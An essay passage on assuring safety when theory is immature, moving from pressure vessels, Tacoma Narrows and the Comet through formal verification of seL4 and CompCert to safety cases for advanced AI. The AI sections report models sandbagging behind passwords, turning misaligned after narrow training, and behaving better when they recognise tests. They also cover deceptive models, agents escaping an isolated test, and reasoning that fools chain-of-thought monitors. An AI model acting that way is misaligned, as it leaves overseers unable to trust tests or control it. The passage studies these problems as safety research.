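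Engineers lacked a theory of fracture. When scientists calculated the strength of metal from the forces between its atoms, they got figures far above the measured strength. Griffith attributed the difference to cracks in real materials, which spread suddenly if they exceed a critical size. Engineers then knew to look for cracks. A modern safety case for a reactor's pressure vessel has to show that inspectors would find any crack above a certain size, that only a considerably bigger crack could break the vessel, and that a crack small enough to be missed cannot grow to the critical size during the vessel's life.

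Passing a pressure test is not enough to show that a vessel is safe. In 1966 engineers at Cockenzie power station in Scotland tested a steel drum with walls 14 centimetres thick. It passed six tests, some of them at about 4,100 pounds per square inch. In the seventh it broke apart at 3,980 because of a crack 9 centimetres deep that dated from its manufacture.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Designers of suspension bridges in the 1930s had a theory that looked mature. Deflection theory accounts for how the cables and deck move under load. It showed that a long, heavy span resists traffic partly through its own weight, so designers could make the deck shallower and cheaper. Leon Moisseiff took this further than anyone before him at Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, where the main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide. On 7 November 1940, a few months after the bridge opened, its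 deck twisted in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, tilting up to 45 degrees each way, until most of the main span fell into the water.

STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of a federal board of engineers. The board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including the steady push of the wind. The designers had left out the way wind can build up the motion of a very flexible deck. Deflection theory wasn't false, but engineers in 1940 didn't know where it stopped being enough. According to the Washington State transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, engineers still use the theory, and they now add an analysis of the wind.

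Some of that knowledge had existed earlier. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against it. But by the 1930s, leading designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The new bridge's deck had also been moving up and down in waves since construction, but STRUCTURE reports that nobody took this to mean the bridge was unsafe.

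The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had open trusses 33 feet deep instead of solid girders 8 feet deep. The US government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for every bridge built with federal money. Engineers still don't have a complete explanation of the collapse. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) cites researchers who find no consensus on what caused the sudden change from vertical waves to twisting. But the board concluded in 1941 that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that further research would make such bridges cheaper. Until that research was done, engineers could use extra steel to make up for what they didn't know.

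### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, carried passengers from 1952 in a pressurised cabin. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* gives the cabin's design strength as 2.5 times its working pressure, when British rules required a factor of 2. Such a margin protects against a single large load, but it is much weaker evidence of resistance to fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated small loads. Each flight loaded the Comet's cabin once. Wanhill, Molent and Barter note that designers in the 1930s concentrated on static strength and gave little or no thought to airframe fatigue.

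In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba. The airline withdrew the fleet and modified it to address every cause that people had thought of. According to the FAA's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the aircraft returned to service in March although nobody yet knew the cause. A second one crashed near Naples in April. Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and pressurised its cabin repeatedly. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that it failed after about 3,060 cycles. The two lost aircraft had each flown only about 1,000. The court of inquiry blamed fatigue for the Elba crash but, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), reached no definite conclusion about Naples because nobody could salvage the wreckage.

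De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and the results had suggested a much longer life. But the cabin section it used had already been through a strength test. The high pressure in that test had stretched the metal around the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched parts, which slowed crack growth there. Aircraft in service had never been under such high pressure, so they lacked this protection. FAA (2011) lists the order of the two tests as the reason for the misleading result.

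A 1956 British rule required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Designers also adopted fail-safe structures, which can carry the load despite a crack until an inspector finds it. I think fail-safe design is the more important change because it still works when the predicted fatigue life is wrong.

### Why an immature theory cannot give definitive assurance

A definitive assurance would settle whether a system is safe in every condition that it may meet. The argument that nobody can give one while the theory is immature goes like this:

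1. A definitive assurance has to cover conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Covering those conditions takes a theory that people know to be adequate there.
3. Nobody knows an immature theory to be adequate there.
4. So nobody can give a definitive assurance while the theory is immature.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is about assurance rather than safety. Many early boilers never exploded, but their owners had no good way to know in advance that they wouldn't.

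Some systems are small enough to test completely, which is a possible objection to the first premise. A four-digit lock has only 10,000 combinations. But a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Even a complete test shows only how the system behaved on the day of the test. To conclude that it will behave the same way next year, people need some theory of how it changes, as the engineers at Cockenzie found with the seventh test. Operators can also restrict a system to conditions they have tested, which makes the untested part smaller and is often the best choice available.

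The history of boilers counts against the second premise. By 1905, British engineers had made explosions rare through trial and error, before anyone had an adequate theory of fracture. Leveson calls this a time-tested but very slow way to learn. It works when people survive the failures and can find out what went wrong, and when the next system resembles the last. The Cockenzie test was designed so that people would survive a failure. It used water, which hardly compresses, so the pressure collapsed as soon as the vessel opened, and the men nearby were soaked and frightened but not seriously injured. Othmar Ammann, who sat on the Tacoma Narrows board, wrote that when new structures go beyond both theory and experience, engineers must accept failures "as a price for human progress". Such failures are easier to accept for a bridge like Tacoma Narrows, whose last users crawled to safety, than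 for a system whose first failure could kill thousands.

Trial and error also leaves people with rules whose reasons they may forget. Nineteenth-century engineers had learned to make bridge decks stiff, but their successors no longer connected stiffness with wind and saw little harm in making decks somewhat less stiff. Trial and error provides a low accident rate among familiar designs, but not definitive assurance about a new one. So the objection shows that people can achieve safety without an adequate theory, but it leaves the premise about assurance mostly intact.

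### Bounding a system that nobody understands

A better objection is that the adequate theory need not describe the system itself. A bounding argument uses a well-tested theory to establish limits on what a system can do, without explaining how the system works. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders has this form, although its limit comes largely from observation.

Conservation of energy is the simplest source of such limits. The Cockenzie drum held about 48 tonnes of water. Compressing that much water to 3,980 pounds per square inch, and stretching the steel around it, takes roughly 10 megajoules, about the energy of 2.4 kilograms of TNT. However the drum breaks, it cannot release more stored energy than that. Air at the same pressure would have stored about 2,600 megajoules, about 260 times as much, so an engineer could work out that water was safer without knowing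 anything about cracks.

The calculation also shows that a bound can fail if it omits a source of energy, even when conservation of energy is not in doubt. It leaves out the weight of the water, which fell on people working underneath. If the water fell ten metres, that added nearly 5 megajoules. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a far worse omission of the same kind when they treated lithium-7 as inert.

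Limiting a system's own energy does not help with some hazards. A computer that controls the gates of a dam uses very little power, but the water behind the gates could do great harm. Engineers have to put the limit where the harm would happen, for example with a mechanical stop that prevents the gates from opening too far whatever the computer commands. Leveson describes how the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software checks. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company eventually added hardware safety devices to the machine.

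Bounds can make up for missing detail within a theory too. Around 1980, Britain's electricity board developed the R6 method for judging cracks in metal. It uses theory and experiments to draw a line on a diagram. A crack on the safe side should not cause a fracture, whatever its exact shape. Engineers test the method by plotting vessels that failed and checking that none falls on the safe side.

So the second premise is too strong. People can cover untested conditions with a mature theory that limits every route to serious harm, even if their theory of the system is immature. If any route lacks such a limit, the argument holds.

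### Theories that only looked mature

The third premise is true by the definition of an immature theory, but it may also apply to theories that people call mature. Deflection theory failed despite a good record and the support of leading designers. Ord and colleagues list larger failures, including Ptolemy's astronomy and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. If any theory may turn out to be wrong, perhaps nobody ever knows that a theory is adequate, and the distinction between mature and immature theories is useless.

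No theory can support a definitive assurance of safety if "definitive" means beyond all possible error, for the reason already given about claims of zero risk. But the word can also mean as reliable as the best-established engineering, where some doubt about the theory remains but is small compared with the other risks. Maturity matters a great deal to this kind of assurance, and designers can lose it by going beyond the experience that made their methods trustworthy, as they did with Moisseiff's bridge and the Comet. The bridge was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge. The Comet's cabin went through a full cycle of pressure on each flight, at a time when regulators were still working out how to test for this.

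A reviewer can therefore ask how far the new system lies outside the range in which people have tested the theory. Reviewers won't catch every error this way. The chromosome count was wrong within its tested range, and so was the belief that a cabin section could be used for both strength and fatigue tests. But the question would have raised serious doubts at Tacoma Narrows, where anybody could compare the deck's proportions with those of earlier bridges.

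### What people can still claim

An immature theory rules out some claims about safety and leaves others available, as the table shows.

| Claim | Can people support it while the theory is immature? |
|---|---|
| The system fails at no more than a stated rate in familiar conditions | Yes, if the record is long enough and the conditions stay the same |
| A failure cannot do more than a stated amount of harm | Yes, if a mature theory limits every route to that harm |
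| This design is safer than the last one against a known fault | Often, from tests that compare the two |
| The system will be safe at a much larger scale | No, unless a bound also holds at that scale |
| Engineers have found every way it can fail | No |
| It cannot cause serious harm in any condition | No, unless bounds rule out all such harm |

The claims that an immature theory can still support are useful, and an operator can design a system that needs only those claims. Leveson recommends keeping systems simple while the science is young and adding complexity slowly as people learn. Her example is a Canadian nuclear shutdown system that, unlike the one at Sizewell B, had only about 6,000 lines of code, so its developers could check it by several methods.

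The claims that fail are the ones people most want for a new and powerful technology. Tests also become less helpful as the technology moves away from past experience. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on theoretical arguments when uncertainty is very high. In a young field such as AI safety, developers may therefore depend most on theory where they have the least evidence that it is adequate.

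## Mathematical proof of safety and the assumptions behind it

Mathematical proof looks like the best way to support a claim of zero risk, because one proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tested. In formal verification, engineers prove that a system meets a precise description of what it should do, usually with a computer checking each step.

### Proving a traffic light safe

Formal verification starts with a model of the system. Suppose a controller runs the lights at a crossroads, one for the north–south road and one for the east–west road. Both lights start red, and once a second the controller applies three rules:

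- A green light stays green or turns amber, depending on traffic.
- An amber light turns red.
- A red light may turn green if the other light is red.

Next comes the specification, a precise statement of what must always be true. Here it is that at least one light is red.

The engineer then tries to prove that the lights start in a safe position and that no step leads from a safe position to an unsafe one. The first claim holds, but the second fails because, when both lights are red, the rule for red lights allows each to turn green, and both may do so in the same second. The failed proof shows exactly how this happens, but a tester could watch the lights for a week without seeing it if cars rarely arrive on both roads at once.

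To fix the fault, the engineer adds a marker that names one of the roads. Only the light on the named road may turn green, and when that light turns from amber to red, the marker moves to the other road. The engineer can now prove that the light on the unnamed road is always red. This is true at the start. While the marker stays put, the unnamed road's light cannot turn green, so it stays red. When the marker moves, the road it leaves becomes the unnamed one, and that road's light has just turned red. So the statement stays true after every step, whatever the traffic does, and the specification follows from it. A computer could also check every case, since the marker and the lights have only 18 combinations, and only six of those can occur.

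The result is certain for the model, but the safety of the crossroads depends on other things. A short circuit might light a green lamp when the controller has signalled red. A driver might ignore the lights. The specification is also too weak, because it allows one light to turn green a second after the other turns red, while a car that entered on amber is still crossing. Cars could therefore collide even if the controller meets its specification.

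The philosopher James Fetzer made a general argument of this kind in 1988. He argued that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory, because proofs apply to abstract things such as algorithms, while a running program is a physical process in a machine. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, replied in an angry letter that he had misrepresented the practice and aims of verification. Another reply is that all applied mathematics has the same limitation. An engineer's calculation is about a model of a bridge, but people still have good reason to want it before they build.

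These replies defend the usefulness of proof, but they don't answer Fetzer's point about certainty. People who verify software make the same point today. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, which explains the proofs for seL4, a well-known piece of verified software, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". How much this matters in practice depends on how verified software has performed.

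### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code always does what its specification requires, provided that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware are correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list on some processors, by checking the compiled program itself. It also proved that programs cannot change or read data without permission.

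The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, and they don't cover about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. seL4's developers see this list of assumptions as an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is fair, but some of the assumptions are hard to defend.

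A mathematical proof of safety can depend on assumptions about how memory chips behave. These chips store data in tiny cells packed close together. In an attack called rowhammer, a program rapidly changes the cells on either side of a protected one, which can disturb it electrically and alter its contents without writing to it. A proof that the program cannot write to the protected cell remains valid, but the chip does not behave like the memory in the proof.

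Timing attacks exploit another gap. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Suppose one program, the Trojan, has access to a secret, and the operating system forbids it to communicate with another program, the spy. The Trojan can still send the secret one bit at a time, by either filling part of the cache or leaving it alone. The spy then measures how long its own data take to load, and a delay shows that the Trojan has pushed them out of the cache. Neither program accesses memory that it isn't allowed to use.

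seL4's proof of confidentiality assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and its developers say openly that they know this to be false. The proof therefore shows only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model, which exclude timing. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built a defence into seL4. It gives each group of programs its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel, and empties the small caches before another group runs. Emptying a cache takes longer when it holds more changed data, so the kernel always waits for the longest time this could take. The defence worked in tests, within the limits of the hardware.

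Those limits were serious because the processors could not clear some of the shared state. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that a newer processor, developed with ETH Zürich, has the missing features, and that his group is now working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on suitable hardware. The proof will still depend on the hardware doing what its makers say.

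Sison also describes a gap between seL4's specification and its reference manual. Developers read the manual to learn how the kernel handles requests from programs. Klein and colleagues had proved that the code matches the formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification matches the manual. A developer could therefore rely on behaviour that no proof covers. The seL4 project warns more generally that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

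### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. Such protocols are known to be hard to program correctly.

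In more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One server relied on each request arriving in a single piece, and crashed when only part of one arrived. Another system used a network service that may lose or repeat messages, although its algorithms required a reliable network. A repeated message could restore an old value, so that a user saw a reply but not the question that prompted it. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could have caused the tools to approve incorrect programs.

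Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues admit that they may have missed faults elsewhere. But the verified systems contrast sharply with unverified ones, since even mature unverified systems had many bugs in their protocols. The faulty parts of the verified systems were typically only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for those parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

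Compilers translate programs into instructions for a processor. Over three years, a University of Utah team that included John Regehr tested 11 compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its central part preserves a program's meaning. The team found six faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong programs, all in a section that the proof did not cover. The team also traced two other problems to CompCert's formal description of a processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number. Another tool caught the resulting bad instructions.

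The Utah team found faults in the central part of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, tests using about six years of processor time had found no wrong translations in CompCert's development version. By then the main developer had extended the proof to more of the compiler, partly because of the bug reports. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer says random tests also helped check the project's formal definition of the C language. The proof can't check that definition because it takes the definition as given.

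So proof seems to work very well on the parts it covers, and the remaining faults are mostly at the boundaries of those parts. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms for software in general, a proof is strong evidence that a program is fault-free, but it doesn't raise the probability to 100%.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want similar proofs for advanced AI, because they doubt that testing can give enough assurance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose that AI systems come with three components:

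- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding this idea with public money through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple.

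This works without anyone understanding the inside of the AI, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. People are harder to leave out, because many of the AI's effects depend on what they do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model need not predict human behaviour. It can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can then check that the AI is safe in every case. The proof about the crossroads treated traffic in this way. But the method becomes less useful as the list grows, and if the list includes drivers ignoring red lights, no controller can pass the check.

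Specifying what to prove is also difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers can specify something easier to measure instead, but a system that optimizes hard enough for that measure may find ways to satisfy it while still doing harm. A more capable AI therefore needs a more accurate specification.

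Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the bolder claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. A short, simple program can check a proof, even one that took great intelligence to find. People could therefore use an AI that they don't trust, as long as it supplies a proof with each program it writes. Computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, but DNA synthesis machines and drones also require proofs of safety, so the plan can fail at several stages.

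In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing verified code and finding the proofs. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which helps with those steps but much less with deciding what to prove.

### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

The most serious objection is that nobody has a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, engineers would have to predict the effects of any sequence on the human body. Current simulations fall well short of that. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though his figure is rhetorical.

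One of the early projects that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest has a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list without simulating a human body. This would be useful, but it would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Even with a perfect proof about a machine's design, a buyer must still establish that the physical machine matches the design, with no defects or hidden changes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks a proof before a machine acts, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. These measures should make cheating harder, but they also depend on a model of how the hardware can fail.

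A less convincing objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories (quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are accurate enough in many conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer about the laws of physics. But as they acknowledge, those laws alone aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, which also depends on detailed facts about human cells.

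Mathematics doesn't rule out such proofs altogether, though some people think it does. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, responds to a paper arguing that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. CSER objects that popular accounts of the paper, if true, would make the established field of formal verification look hopeless. Results of this kind show that no single method can settle the question for every possible program. Engineers don't need such a method, because they can build programs that they know how to verify, as the developers of seL4 did.

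Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general complaint that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only what happens under the plan it chooses, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The necessary model might also exist only inside an AI that is already dangerous. Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Fonseca and colleagues' study supports this, because once they knew which assumptions the proofs relied on, they could write tests for them.

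### What a probabilistic guarantee is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how doubt about the world model weakens a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The system should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day, 55% for a week and close to zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would need ε to be about one in three billion. If observation were the only evidence for that figure, the rule of three would require about 300 years in which the model was never wrong. A developer who turns to proof because testing takes too long may therefore face the same problem when justifying the world model.

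The formula gives only a lower limit, and many errors in a model do no harm. But an AI trying to get around its restrictions would look for the harmful ones, as people did with rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can do what is impossible in the real world, but a proof only shows that something is impossible in the model.

Weaker guarantees can still be valuable. A system with a 99% guarantee may be much safer than one with no guarantee, and proofs about ordinary software would remove many of the weaknesses that attackers now use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials, a requirement that is fairly easy to specify. But an intruder might still steal the credentials through a channel that the proof ignores, as in a timing attack. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but he says that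 this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that developers who used only such tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

A machine-checked proof can remove nearly all calculation errors and many design faults, such as two conflicting signals turning green together. It cannot show that the theory is true or that the specification describes the right behavior. A proof therefore does little for a company whose doubts are mostly about its theory, and much more for one whose main problem is faulty code.

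People can think advanced AI is extremely dangerous without demanding proof that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and probably wouldn't be worth the cost. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they object to superhuman AI because they expect disaster by default. Showing that zero risk is an unreasonable standard therefore doesn't answer their argument, which is that the risk is enormous.

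## Safety cases for advanced AI while its science is immature

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. To argue that it is safe, they rely on tests, safeguards and what they know about its training, but the theories connecting these to safety are still immature. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" and titled one section "Intellect we don't fully understand".

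Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort the available arguments into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. (This is meant for systems much more powerful than today's.)

### The theory behind each argument

To argue that a model lacks an ability, testers set it hard tasks and show that it fails them. This is good evidence only if they got the model's best performance, which researchers call eliciting its capabilities. Better instructions, extra tools or a little more training can all raise a score, and no theory predicts by how much. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained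 a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. But the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which is likely for tasks beyond human ability.

An inability argument can also go out of date, because it covers the model only with the tools the testers gave it, and someone may later give the model better ones.

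A developer who can't claim that a model is incapable of causing harm may argue that safeguards, such as monitoring its actions and restricting its access, would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it. This argument doesn't require knowing what the model is inclined to do, just as engineers can put bounds on systems they don't understand. But it depends on an estimate of how well the model can get around restrictions, rather than on a physical law like conservation of energy, which engineers use to set bounds for a pressure vessel.

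Many monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to produce it regardless of what it actually does. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, developers will depend more on safeguards while having weaker evidence that those safeguards work.

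The argument from trustworthiness needs a theory of how behaviour learned in training generalises to new situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how far away such a theory is. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. It then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. Researchers have since proposed explanations, but a mature theory would have predicted the result.

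Looking inside the model could reduce the guesswork. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models reached its answers, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to Olson's *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026). Researchers who search only a small part of a model may find a problem there, but they can't rule out problems in the rest.

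Relying on AI advisers requires all of these theories at once, because somebody first has to show that the advisers are competent and honest.

### Models that recognise tests

All these arguments use tests, and a test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

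There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly, for example by lying or by quietly sabotaging a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning, they found that making it more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

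These models are more than a year old, and the exact rates don't carry over to newer ones. But OpenAI still treats the problem as serious. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its September 2026 guidelines to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set a level of recognition at which work must stop.

An invented example shows why this matters for a safety case. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A model with the tendency misbehaves in 5% of tests if it doesn't recognise them as tests, and in none if it recognises them all. The table shows what the developer's estimate should be after a run of tests without misbehaviour.

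| Clean tests | If a harmful model certainly can't recognise the tests | If there is a 10% chance that it recognises them all | If there is a 50% chance that it recognises them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | below 1 in a billion | 1.1% | 5.3% |

After the first hundred tests, more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence in the last two columns. The developer would learn more by making the tests harder to recognise, or by studying the model in real use. The problem is much milder if the model recognises only some of the tests, at random. If it recognised nine in ten, the remaining tenth would still provide evidence, and the developer would need about ten times as many tests.

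Tests of behaviour are a better reason to stop a release than to approve one. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, but bad behaviour counts against it whether or not it recognises the test. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without the user's permission, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

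Testers also miss failures that they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. When staff began limited use of it, it failed in ways that no test before deployment had captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Any claim that the earlier tests covered every important failure would have been false, and nobody could have learned this from the tests. Assumptions about isolation also proved false in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

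### Measuring confidence and understanding

A safety case built on doubtful theory should at least state how much doubt there is. Barrett and colleagues attempted this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier. They estimated confidence in each of the most basic claims in an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. In their version, all the experts were language models.

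Other people can easily repeat this procedure and inspect the reasons behind each number. But simulated experts may share the same mistakes, particularly if one model plays them all, so close agreement among them is weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, but thought the attempt worthwhile because it improved the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which doubts to investigate first.

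A number also doesn't show that the person making the decision understands the argument. Companies release models under time pressure, and AI can now write a polished safety case that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers write a short safety case about themselves, with the top-level claim that they understand enough to make the decision. They would have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this was the right decision to consider rather than an alternative. They should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. Suggested exercises include defending the safety case without help from AI and responding to an AI-generated argument that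 sounds plausible but contains a flaw.

Nobody can master every part of a long safety case, so decision-makers may defer to specialists if they explain why they trust them. They also keep a register of what they don't understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. If an executive needs only the result of a test, not knowing how the test works is harmless, and the executive records the gap and moves on. If the decision depends on an assumption that the executive only partly understands, the executive has three options: resolve the doubt, defer to someone they have good reason to trust, or not make the decision.

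This second question makes the register useful. An honest register for a powerful AI model would probably include how its training generalises, and a decision that relies on the model's trustworthiness depends on that. Deferring to specialists would not help much, since they don't know how the training generalises either.

The proposal also includes a search for safety cases that hang together only because something is missing. Warning signs include a case that becomes consistent when its writers narrow the boundary of the system, and one in which the views of dissenting experts have vanished. A decision-maker who feels uneasy without knowing why should treat the feeling as a reason to look for such omissions.

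Barrett, Bloomfield and their colleagues tried the method on two examples. One was the case about AI-written robot code described earlier, for which they played staff at a fictional company. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, and the exercise changed both the case and the design. They withdrew a justification for human oversight taken from DeepMind's case and added three challenges about timing: the delay between finding bad code and responding to it, growth in the AI's abilities while the safety claim was still in force, and bad code already inside robots that customers had bought. They also found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which developers don't currently supply.

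Their other example was the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are far greater. They found they could still apply the method, and remarked that if people cannot understand very advanced AI, knowing this may itself be useful.

Both trials are weak evidence that the method improves decisions. Its developers ran the trials themselves, one of the companies was imaginary, and they have not yet given the exercises to a real decision-maker. The trials did show that people can fill in the forms and that doing so exposes gaps.

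### Whether the method suits AI

Some safety engineers think that what AI researchers call safety cases leave out too much of the original method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that these researchers justify the method by its record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That justification fails if they leave out what made the method work there. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before its release are only one part of the evidence. AI researchers mostly start a safety case after the model exists, and then argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

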